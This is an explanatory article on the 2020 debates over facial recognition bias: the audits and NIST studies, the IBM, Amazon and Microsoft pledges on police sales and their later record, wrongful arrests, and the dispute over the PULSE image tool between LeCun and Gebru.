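# AI ethics in summer 2020: Black Lives Matter, facial recognition and bias in machine learning

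## Background: facial recognition, its audits and the protests of 2020

On 25 May 2020 Derek Chauvin, a white police officer in Minneapolis, murdered George Floyd, a handcuffed Black man, by pressing his knee into Floyd's neck for several minutes, even after Floyd had stopped moving. Protests against racism and police violence followed across the United States and abroad, many under the banner of Black Lives Matter, a movement that began in 2013. The protests also drew attention to how police use technology to track people, as Pisani (2020) noted in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*.

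AI companies and researchers responded within weeks. On 2 June NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, issued a statement. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it was leaving the general facial recognition market. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its Rekognition service, and on 11 June Microsoft said that it would not supply facial recognition to US police for the time being. From 20 June researchers argued over PULSE, an image tool that had turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. On 23 June researchers published a letter opposing a paper that claimed to detect criminals from their faces.

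Much of the case against the companies' products came from audits, in which outsiders tested systems on sale and compared their error rates across groups of people. The audits measured different things depending on what the software does.

### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition is software that matches a face image to a known person. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps. A detector first finds the face in the picture. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template. Developers train this network on photographs labelled by identity, so that pictures of the same person give similar templates and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones, even when none of them appeared in the training data. The software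 then compares two templates and computes a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and a score at or above it counts as a match.

Verification compares one face with one picture, such as a traveller's face with a passport photograph. Identification searches a whole database for one face, as when police look for a suspect among mugshots. In both uses, the software can match pictures of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two pictures of the same person (a missed match). Raising the threshold, which is the similarity score required for a match, reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Operators nearly always use the same threshold for everybody, so a group gets more false matches if the software tends to give high similarity scores to different people within it.

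Facial analysis is a different task from facial recognition. It estimates an attribute such as sex, age or expression from one face, without identifying the person. An analysis program chooses from built-in categories, such as "male" and "female", while a recognition network has no built-in categories for particular people. Amazon sold both under the name Rekognition, but they work differently, so an error rate for one does not apply to the other.

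A false match rate that looks negligible for a single comparison can produce frequent errors in a database search. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against photographs of 500 known cheats, using software that falsely matches one pair of strangers in a million. Each visitor goes through 500 comparisons, so the chance of a false match is about 1 in 2,000. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino can expect to flag about five of them wrongly.

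Police databases are far larger than that. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a general formula for the chance that a search for someone who is not in the database returns at least one wrong person. The formula is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate for one comparison and N is the number of photographs in the database. If f is one in a million and N is one million, the chance is 63 per cent. The formula does not hold for a significant minority of search algorithms, which work differently. Some of these keep false alarms roughly constant as the database grows.

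Unequal false match rates also affect database searches. In another of NIST's examples, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons but two men only once in 10 million. About 20% of searches for women who are not in the database then return someone else, compared with 0.8% of such searches for men, even though the database holds fewer women.

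### The audits of 2018 and 2019

The best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested facial analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two collections of faces that researchers used as benchmarks. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one and 86.2 per cent of the other, so a product could score well overall while failing on darker faces. They then assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and graded each face on a scale of skin types that dermatologists use. The products' error rates on this set reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

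Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test for their 2019 paper *Actionable Auditing* and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The three companies from the first audit had released new versions of their products, with error rates for darker-skinned women that were between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon's product got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong about 31 per cent of the time and made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

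The pattern of companies fixing what an auditor has measured appeared again in October 2019. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which was new to such audits, on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin. In guessing sex, Microsoft and Amazon now had accuracy gaps of half a percentage point or less between their best and worst groups, while Clarifai had a gap of 19.1 points. In guessing age, which the earlier audits had not covered, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points and were least accurate for darker-skinned women. The celebrities in the four groups differed in average age, which may explain some of the age gap.

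Amazon publicly attacked the 2019 audit. Its main objection was that the researchers had tested facial analysis, so their results did not apply to facial recognition, the function that police would use. It also complained that they had not tested the current version of its software. A group of AI scholars, including a Turing Award winner, defended the work and called on Amazon to stop selling the software to police. Amazon was right that the results did not measure the accuracy of facial recognition. Grother and colleagues, who had no product to defend, also complained that people widely cited studies of sex classification as evidence against recognition algorithms that those studies had never tested. This left open whether Rekognition recognized faces equally well across groups, but the errors in facial analysis were still real faults in a product on sale.

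In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, built a database of 25,000 arrest photographs and used Rekognition to search it for every sitting member of Congress. The software matched 28 members to mugshots of other people. Eleven of the 28, almost 40 per cent, were people of colour, who held about a fifth of the seats in Congress, but eleven cases are too few to measure a racial gap precisely. Checking some 535 members against 25,000 photographs takes over 13 million comparisons, so the false match rate was roughly one in 480,000. At that rate, the search still linked one member in twenty to a stranger's arrest.

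Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the match threshold too low, as Vanian (2020) recounts in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*. The ACLU had used the default of 80 per cent, and Amazon said that it recommended 99 per cent for police work. These percentages are points on Amazon's own scale, and NIST warns that no similarity score can be read as the probability of a match. A higher threshold would certainly have removed many of the false matches, perhaps all of them. But the reply fits police practice less well, because police have historically searched with no threshold at all. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, whether or not the right person is in the database, and an officer picks among them. The result then depends on the officer, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people often compare unfamiliar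 faces poorly.

### NIST's study of 2019

In December 2019 NIST published by far the largest study of the question, and this one concerned recognition. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots and pictures from visa files, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition for testing.

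Most of the algorithms had different error rates for different groups, mainly in false matches. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among those born in Eastern Europe. In US mugshots, false match rates were highest for American Indians and also raised for African Americans and Asians. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

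Some of the findings do not fit well with the simple explanation that the software fails on dark skin. In the mugshots, Black faces had the lowest rate of missed matches. Several algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the make-up of the training data matters, though NIST did not investigate causes. A few developers, including Idemia and NEC, supplied search algorithms in which NIST could detect no difference in false matches between groups.

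The industry replied that the error rates were small even where the ratios between groups were large. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an example from the study in which the false match rate for Black women was 0.1 per cent, ten times the rate for white men but still only one comparison in a thousand. It adds that the weakest algorithms in NIST's tests are unlikely to reach the market. That is fair, but the argument about small error rates holds only for uses like unlocking a phone, not for searching a database. By the formula above, a search of only 1,000 photographs of Black women at that rate would return a wrong person 63 per cent of the time, against about 10 per cent for white men at theirs. Operators would have to use a stricter threshold for searches, but that would not by itself make the error rates equal across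 groups.

### Where the differences stand now

Algorithms have improved a great deal since these error rates were measured. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from June 2026, Grother (2026) puts the success rate of a database search at 100 per cent when it uses a recent leading algorithm and a photograph of reasonable quality, and the database holds a picture of the right person that is not too old. His remaining caveats include demographic differences, twins and deliberate attacks.

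NIST's figures from December 2025 show how large those differences can still be. NIST used 858,098 photographs to search a database of about 350,000 people, and compared results for men and women born in four regions. It set each algorithm's threshold so that 1 in 500 searches for East European women who were not in the database returned a wrong person. Of the algorithms NIST singles out, the one most consistent across groups had no group with more than three times that rate. The least consistent had a rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women, or about four wrong results in every ten searches. The database held over three times as many East Asian as East European women, which created more chances of error but explains only a small part of the gap. NIST also reports that in one-to-one comparisons, one algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and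 about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that tracks current algorithms, false matches are more common in some groups than in others even when the photos are excellent, so better cameras will not close this gap. One possible cause is too few faces from a group in the training data. Poor photography does contribute to missed matches, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin. Some developers have largely evened out their false matches and others have not, so whether facial recognition is biased depends on the product, and NIST has advised buyers since 2019 to know their algorithm.

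### What an audit can and cannot show

An audit can show that one version of a product makes more errors on some groups than on others for a particular set of images. Such findings date quickly. In *Two-Face* (2021), Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues reran the celebrity photographs from *Saving Face* through Microsoft's and Amazon's products and found that accuracy in guessing age had dropped by more than 15 per cent for both. Results also may not hold for other kinds of picture. NIST's 2019 study, for example, used no surveillance video or images from the internet. Audits can also make later audits harder. Raji and colleagues report that after the early audits, IBM withdrew facial recognition from its public service and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall.

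The products that drew the criticism also often differed from those that police used. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University who had searched public records, told Pisani that she had found only two US agencies using or testing Rekognition. Many others relied on less familiar suppliers, such as NEC, Idemia and Cognitec. Search algorithms from two of these companies did best on equality in NIST's study, although a police force may well run an older version than the one NIST tested.

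An accuracy test cannot measure the harm from police use of facial recognition, because that harm depends on what officers do with a match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after misidentification by facial recognition, as of March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The software misidentified her, but officers should have caught the error from surveillance footage, which showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

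Accuracy also does not settle whether police should have the tool at all. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future predicted in Vanian's report that Amazon would spend its moratorium improving the software, making it "even more effective as an Orwellian surveillance tool". On that view, a perfectly unbiased system would be worse than a faulty one, and no error rate could count in its favour. Raji and colleagues, several of whom had built their reputations on audits, took a position close to this. They held that a bad audit result is reason enough to halt a product's use, but that a good one cannot by itself justify deploying it.

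## The companies' promises to stop selling to police, and the record since

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made their announcements between 8 and 11 June 2020, and they promised different things. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced its decision in a letter to five Democratic members of Congress, which the blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints in full. Amazon published a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made his promise in a video interview, which the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* quotes.

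| | IBM (8 June) | Amazon (10 June) | Microsoft (11 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | "General purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | Amazon's facial recognition technology | Facial recognition |
| Customers affected | All | Police, with no country named | US police departments |
| Duration | No end date | One year | No end date |
| Condition for ending | None | None, though Amazon hoped Congress would pass rules within the year | A national law "grounded in human rights" |
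| Exceptions | Reportedly, support for existing clients | Groups that search for trafficked people and missing children | None stated |

IBM's letter withdraws a product without specifically refusing to sell to the police. It opposes the use of anyone's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, but it also recommends body cameras and "modern data analytics techniques" for policing. It never defines "general purpose". The exception for existing clients comes from a report by the news site Axios. According to ASIS's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*, which relays that report, IBM would keep supporting clients who already had the software but would not "market, sell, or update" it.

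Amazon's statement does not specify whether federal agencies count as police, or what would happen to police forces that already had accounts. It does not mention race or George Floyd, whom IBM's letter names. Microsoft's promise was the only one with a condition. Smith said that Microsoft did not then supply facial recognition to any US police department, so the promise did not end any existing business.

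### Why the companies acted in June 2020

The protests best explain the timing, and they had also made the technology itself an issue. In the week before IBM's letter, Joy Buolamwini and colleagues at the Algorithmic Justice League warned that police could use facial recognition on the protesters, and that Black people were more exposed to both surveillance and false identification (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*).

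The protests also led Democrats in Congress to introduce the Justice in Policing Act on 8 June, and IBM addressed its letter to leading sponsors the same day. Amazon said it was pausing police use because Congress "appears ready" to regulate. According to BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police*, the bill would have blocked real-time facial recognition on footage from federal officers' body cameras. That would not have affected most police searches.

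Some of the decisions had origins before the protests. Axios reported that IBM had reached its decision over several months, and IBM had already removed facial recognition from its public service after the early audits. Amazon had faced a campaign since May 2018, when the ACLU revealed that it was selling Rekognition to police. Nearly 100 organisations called on the company to stop selling to government, and Amazon employees made a similar demand in a letter to its chief executive, Jeff Bezos. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* notes that shareholders voted on proposals about Rekognition on 27 May 2020, two days after Floyd's murder. They rejected the proposals. Amazon had resisted the campaign for two years, so the campaign alone cannot explain why it gave way on 10 June. But because of the campaign, Amazon already faced a well-known demand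 when the protests began.

The companies probably gave up little revenue in 2020. Clare Garvie had found hardly any US agencies using Rekognition, and the best-known police customer, the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, was paying about $7 a month for its searches in 2019. The companies may also have given up future sales, but nobody outside them can estimate how much those would have been worth.

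Amazon and Microsoft also wanted a federal law, and Smith had campaigned for one for two years. FedScoop reported that his model was a law passed in March 2020 by Washington, Microsoft's home state. It required suppliers to allow tests of their products, and police to get a warrant except in emergencies. The ACLU objected to this sort of law. In *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, Vanian (2020) quotes ACLU attorney Matt Cagle, who accused Microsoft of promoting state bills that would "legitimize and expand" police use. Smith's condition is consistent with that complaint, since it would allow sales to police to begin once a law was in place.

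Evan Greer of Fight for the Future called Amazon's pause "nothing more than a public relations stunt" and said that Amazon wanted its own lawyers to help write the rules (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*). Others welcomed the announcements and asked for more. The ACLU (2020) was glad that Amazon was "finally recognizing the dangers" but wanted a halt with no fixed end, and New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) called on legislators to stop police use altogether. Richard Grenell, a former acting director of national intelligence, objected to Microsoft's refusal to sell to police and wanted the government to bar the company from federal contracts.

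Greer had good reason to be suspicious, because Amazon gave up little by pausing and had an interest in the law it asked for. But Amazon has kept some form of the moratorium for more than six years, long after the publicity faded, which is hard to explain as just a stunt.

### Who supplied the police

Smith himself warned that if responsible companies "cede this market to those that are not prepared to make a stand", Black Americans might be no better off. The Independent reported in 2021 that most police departments used lesser-known firms. Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from websites into a searchable database, said early in 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its service in the past year.

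A wrongful arrest that became public on 24 June 2020 shows how little the three companies' decisions affected such searches. In January, Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and daughters. They held him for about 30 hours over watches stolen from a shop. The Michigan State Police had run a search with a still from the shop's security video, and the software had returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Detectives then showed a security contractor a set of photographs that included his. She picked him out, but she had seen the thief only in the same video.

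The software came from DataWorks Plus, which resold recognition algorithms made by NEC and Rank One Computing. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had no part in the search, so making their promises years earlier would not have protected Williams. The officers' procedure also mattered, because the security contractor could add no independent evidence. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone.

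### Whether the companies kept their promises

Terms of service, contracts and official disclosures can show whether a company kept its promise as worded, but not how much police would have used the product without the promise. Amazon's case also lacks a baseline for comparison. TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech* noted that it was unclear how many police agencies had used Rekognition before the pause.

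**Amazon.** On 18 May 2021, about three weeks before the moratorium was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice". It gave no reasons, according to an AFP report in Courthouse News. The May 2026 service terms of AWS, the Amazon cloud business that sells Rekognition, still included the moratorium, but in narrower wording than in 2020. The original moratorium covered police use of Amazon's "facial recognition technology". The current terms cover only the use of the face comparison feature by "police departments" in criminal investigations, and they exempt searches for missing persons. Amazon was already using the narrower wording with shareholders in 2022.

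The same terms also set rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on an identification in a way that could affect civil liberties. Sustained surveillance of one person requires an independent review, such as a court order, unless there is a threat of death or serious harm. The agency must also tell the public how it uses the technology. If the moratorium covered every such agency, these rules would currently apply to nobody. Amazon may be keeping them for when it lifts the moratorium, or it may not regard some agencies, such as the FBI, as police departments.

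In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the department's list of its AI systems included "Project Tyr", which the FBI was starting. The project would customize Rekognition to find images containing nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". Amazon said it was false to suggest it had relaxed the moratorium and noted, correctly, that Rekognition has many functions that do not involve faces. Searching pictures for weapons would not break the promise, even as Amazon worded it in 2020. The entry therefore does not establish a breach, but neither Amazon nor the department would say whether the FBI had access to facial recognition.

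Charles Forrest, a former senior account manager at AWS, made a more serious accusation in a British employment case, alleging that Amazon had sold Rekognition to UK police. According to his documents, the Police National Database had run it on millions of mugshots, and police also used it with body cameras. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reported the claims but had not verified the documents, and noted that some of them seemed to treat any use of AWS as use of Rekognition. Amazon denied breaking its moratorium and said it had dismissed Forrest for gross misconduct.

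Biometric Update's *Amazon firm* cites separate reporting by the Financial Times that UK police kept and used Rekognition after the announcement, and notes that Amazon had never publicly promised to close existing police accounts. The published record shows no ruling that settles the matter. In June 2025 an appeal tribunal held that a lower tribunal had been wrong to throw out Forrest's claims without properly considering whether a fair trial was still possible, as Cloisters' *EAT sets key precedents on striking out for non-compliance* explains. The appeal tribunal ruled on procedure and did not test what he said about the police.

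**IBM.** IBM's promise is the hardest to reconcile with what the company did next. News broke in August 2020 that it had a £7 million contract with the UK Home Office, the interior ministry. According to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*, IBM would build an interface for police to search several databases, using the matching algorithm of the existing Police National Database. IBM was therefore helping police run searches, though apparently not with its own recognition software.

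In 2023 IBM signed a much larger Home Office contract, worth £54.7 million, for a platform to match fingerprints and faces. According to Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, the contract notice lists fingerprint matching first, then facial recognition for immigration, and finally "facial matching for law enforcement". The platform would compare one face with a whole database. In September 2020 IBM had said this "one-to-many" matching was the type most likely to serve mass surveillance and racial profiling. ERP Today's *IBM changes face with $70m UK Gov recognition software deal* reports that the contract runs for five years, with an option for three more.

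IBM denied any conflict with its promise. It said the platform was not general purpose and could not take in video, so it could not pick faces out of a crowd. Campaigners at Black Lives Matter UK and Amnesty International rejected this. The dispute has no clear answer because IBM's policy paper also used the term "general purpose" without specifically defining it, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear*. IBM can say it kept its promise as worded, but most people who read in 2020 that IBM was leaving facial recognition would not have expected it to build a face-matching system for police three years later. TechSpot found that Krishna's letter had been gone from IBM's website since early 2022.

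Microsoft has kept its promise and added other restrictions. Its *Transparency Note* for its face service still forbids any use by or for a US police department, and customers must agree to this when they set up the service. Since 2022, new customers have had to apply for access to facial recognition, under rules the company announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Microsoft also retired its general-purpose tools for guessing sex, age and emotion, including the function the audits had tested.

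One of Microsoft's later rules bars police worldwide from using real-time facial recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras to look for suspects among people they pass. Microsoft refused a California police department that wanted to do this, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. Where the ban on US police does not apply, law enforcement may still use the technology for some tasks, such as identifying a suspect already in custody. One passage describes the ban as covering "state or local police", which leaves it unclear whether federal agencies are included. Microsoft now says the ban will last until "strong regulation" is in force, whereas Smith had asked for a national law.

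### Laws, arrests and police use by late 2026

Congress never passed the law that Amazon and Microsoft had asked for. The House passed the Justice in Policing Act in June 2020 and March 2021, but the Senate did not. A separate bill to suspend federal use of facial recognition, introduced in June 2020 and revived in later sessions, did not reach a vote in either chamber. Amazon's pause on police sales, originally set at one year to give Congress time to act, became indefinite.

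Cities and states moved faster, and by May 2021 the ACLU of Washington (2021) listed 15 cities and towns that had prohibited police use of facial recognition, including San Francisco, Boston and Minneapolis, as well as two states, Virginia and Vermont. Unlike a company's promise, these laws bound police whichever company supplied the software. But Virginia allowed police to use the technology again, under conditions, from July 2022, and New Orleans loosened its ban the same month. California's temporary bar on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023.

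Wrongful arrests have continued. In June 2026 CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen, more than the Federation of American Scientists had documented in March. Both counts are minimums, since they include only cases in which someone learned that police had used the software and made it public. Neither can be used to calculate how often such errors occur, because nobody knows how many searches police run.

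Recent lawsuits mostly concern what officers did after a facial recognition match. In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint while she was looking after four young children. She spent six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*). Her complaint alleges that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest and had nothing to corroborate it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Another lawsuit concerns police in Reno, Nevada, and a match from a private security system (Burt, 2026, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*). Refusing to sell to police does not necessarily prevent a case like that, because a private business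 can own the software and pass the result to an officer.

Courts have also begun to set limits. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a bad cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit and held that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Vizcay Osorio alleges in his complaint that the department's own policy already treated a face recognition match as only a lead. If so, the detective ignored an existing rule, which is a reason to doubt that written safeguards like those in Amazon's terms are enough by themselves.

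Government use of facial recognition has meanwhile spread beyond the searches debated in 2020. Since 2025, US immigration agents have used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people in the street and compare their faces with government records. British police search more than 19 million custody photographs. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces knew the system was biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities. The forces successfully lobbied to keep using it after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late 2025. Its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

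London's police also use live facial recognition to check crowds against a watchlist. They stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after the software wrongly matched him to his brother, and he challenged the force's policy in court. On 21 April 2026 the High Court ruled the policy lawful, as the law firm CMS reports in *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

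## The PULSE image tool and the argument between LeCun and Gebru

While the companies were making their announcements, AI researchers were arguing about PULSE, an experimental program from Duke University that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. Nobody sold PULSE or used it for police work. But when it turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man, Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru, two of the best-known people in the field, disagreed in public over what the error meant.

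### How PULSE works

Upsampling means producing a sharp, high-resolution image consistent with a blurred, low-resolution one. PULSE can go from 16 × 16 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024, so each input pixel becomes 4,096 output pixels. A vast number of different faces shrink to the same input, so the input alone cannot determine what the original looked like. Earlier programs learned to minimise the average pixel-by-pixel difference from the true picture. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) explain in *PULSE* that the best answer by that measure is an average of all the faces that match the input, which looks smeared.

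PULSE instead looks for one sharp face that fits. It relies on a generator, a trained model that produces new images resembling its training images. This generator, Nvidia's StyleGAN, had learned from FFHQ, a collection of face photographs from the website Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of numbers, z, into a face, G(z), and a small change in the numbers gives a slightly different face. PULSE starts from random numbers, generates the face, shrinks it to the size of the input and measures how much the two small pictures differ. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. After 100 rounds of this, which take about five seconds, the search has succeeded if

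‖DS(G(z)) − I_LR‖ ≤ ε

Here DS is the shrinking operation, I_LR is the low-resolution input and ε is a small tolerance. The invented face, once shrunk, must look almost exactly like the input. PULSE also keeps z within the region where StyleGAN produces realistic faces, because a looser search often returns distorted faces or things that are not faces.

The condition does not require the face to belong to the person in the original photograph, or to anyone of the same race. The university's announcement, Duke Today's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020), accordingly said that PULSE could not identify people. But it could produce convincing pictures. In a test, 40 raters gave its faces an average score of 3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for real photographs and 2.92 for the best competing program.

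### The white Obama

On 19 June 2020 the programmer Denis Malimonov published Face Depixelizer, an online demo that let anyone try PULSE. The next day a Twitter user gave it a pixelated but recognisable photograph of Obama and posted the white face it produced. Robert Osazuwa Ness, a research engineer, then ran PULSE on his own computer and also got white faces from pictures of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Lucy Liu, according to VICE's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*.

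Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, found the same pattern in a large set of faces. They shrank the faces, ran them through PULSE and used a classifier to compare each face before and after. PULSE changed the race of 76.4 per cent of the Black faces, 34.3 per cent of the Asian faces and 0.5 per cent of the white ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the test faces were artificial and the classifier makes mistakes, but the gap is very wide. PULSE also removed the glasses from 89.8 per cent of the faces that had them, which suggests that it generally replaces uncommon features with common ones.

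### The exchange on Twitter

Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State, tweeted that the Obama image showed the dangers of bias in AI. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, responded on 21 June: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He explained that PULSE made everyone look white because its generator had learned mainly from pictures of white people. If someone trained the same system on photographs from Senegal, he said, everyone would look African.

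Timnit Gebru replied that she was sick of this framing. She had co-written *Gender Shades* and co-led Google's ethical AI team until that December, when she left in a dispute over a research paper. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote, and she asked LeCun to listen to people from marginalised communities. She also referred him to a tutorial she had just given with a colleague at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, where she had argued that fairness is about society as well as data sets and mathematics, as Johnson (2020) recounts in VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*.

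On 22 June LeCun answered with a thread of 17 tweets. He denied having said that data was the only cause of bias and listed five: the data, the features a system uses, the model's architecture, the objective it optimises and how people deploy it. He maintained that the bias in PULSE clearly came from the data. He ended by asking for a "non-emotional and rational" discussion in which people did not assume bad intent. Gebru wrote that she had better things to do and withdrew. LeCun said he was sad that she would not discuss the substance.

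In *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion*, Kurenkov (2020) collected many of the reactions. The philosopher Shannon Vallor complained that LeCun had lectured without asking a single question, and had then told a Black woman scholar to control her emotions. Others called the thread condescending because it explained the subject to an expert. LeCun's defenders thought he was arguing patiently and in good faith, and that his critics were misrepresenting him. LeCun said he had written the thread for everyone following the exchange, most of whom knew less about the subject than Gebru. He also endorsed an anonymous user's worry that the social justice movement was making it harder to debate ideas.

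On 25 June LeCun told Gebru that he admired her work and was sorry that the way he had communicated "became the story". She answered that it had become the story because it was part of a pattern of marginalisation. That Sunday he left Twitter, asking people to stop attacking one another, and Gebru in particular, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias*.

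LeCun and Gebru were mostly answering different questions, so it is possible to agree with both. LeCun was explaining what had caused one error by PULSE, while Gebru was talking about what causes harm in general and whose views are heard when researchers discuss it.

LeCun and Gebru disagreed less about harm in general than their tone suggests, since LeCun's own list of causes included deployment. The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams supports Gebru's view, because better training data would not have fixed the detectives' procedure.

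The critics who said LeCun did not listen have a point, although experiments cannot settle the question. The organisers of CVPR had called Gebru's tutorial required viewing, and Johnson saw no sign in LeCun's posts that he had engaged with her research. Writing for a wide audience is a good reason to explain the basics, but it does not account for the remarks about emotion. Nothing shows that he meant to slight her, and Kurenkov, who thought the criticism fair, did not claim that he did.

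### Researchers' responsibility and engineers' responsibility

LeCun had also said that avoiding bias was a task for engineers more than for researchers, because bias does more damage in a product than in an academic paper. Deborah Raji, who had worked on the audits of facial analysis, told The Verge (*What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)*, 2020) that she could not understand how the head of an industrial laboratory could take this position. She said that research sets the norms for what engineers deploy. LeCun replied that he had never suggested otherwise. David Ha, a researcher at Google, objected that if the field measures its progress on biased data, its methods will come to reflect that bias, and engineers cannot then fix everything by retraining.

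Some people defended LeCun's view on practical grounds. They argued that researchers have to use the same flawed datasets as their predecessors to compare results, and that collecting new data is expensive. They thought it was enough to state the flaws openly.

PULSE supports Raji and Ha's argument. Menon and colleagues had tested it on CelebA HQ, the standard benchmark, in which almost 90 per cent of the faces are white. The search found a matching face every time, and the problem went unnoticed until the public tried the program. No engineering stage came first in which someone could have caught it, because an outsider put the research code online as a demo. LeCun was right that the stakes are higher in a product, which is a reason for engineers to take more care, but it does not excuse researchers from testing on a wider range of faces.

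The Duke team responded by adding a section on bias and a model card to the paper. A model card is a short document that lists a model's intended uses, test results and limits, and Gebru had helped introduce the format in 2019. The PULSE card describes the face version as purely an art project and warns against using it for identification. The critic Fabian Offert asked why the researchers had used faces at all, given that they expected the method to be useful in fields like medicine and astronomy.

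### What caused the error

In the new section, Menon and colleagues examined four possible explanations.

One possible explanation for PULSE's bias toward white faces was that StyleGAN could produce plenty of non-white faces, but only from inputs outside the region that PULSE searches. PULSE's developers varied the size of the region and saw no effect.

Another possible explanation was that PULSE might fail more often on people of colour. This was plausible because of a flaw in the original code, which returned a face even when the search found none that met the condition. To test this, the team ran PULSE five times on each of 100 photographs per group from FairFace, a racially balanced dataset. It found a matching face in 79.2 per cent of runs for Black people, 83.4 per cent for white people and 90.2 per cent for Latinos, with the other groups at 87 per cent or slightly more. White faces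 had the second-lowest success rate, so failed searches cannot be the main cause. With so few photographs, the gap between Black and white faces could also be due to chance.

These percentages measure how often PULSE found a face that matched the low-resolution input when shrunk, whatever the face's race. The team used FairFace only to test PULSE and did not retrain it. *Image Resolution in Black and White*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, wrongly reported that the team had retrained the system on more diverse data and then got race right 79 to 90 per cent of the time.

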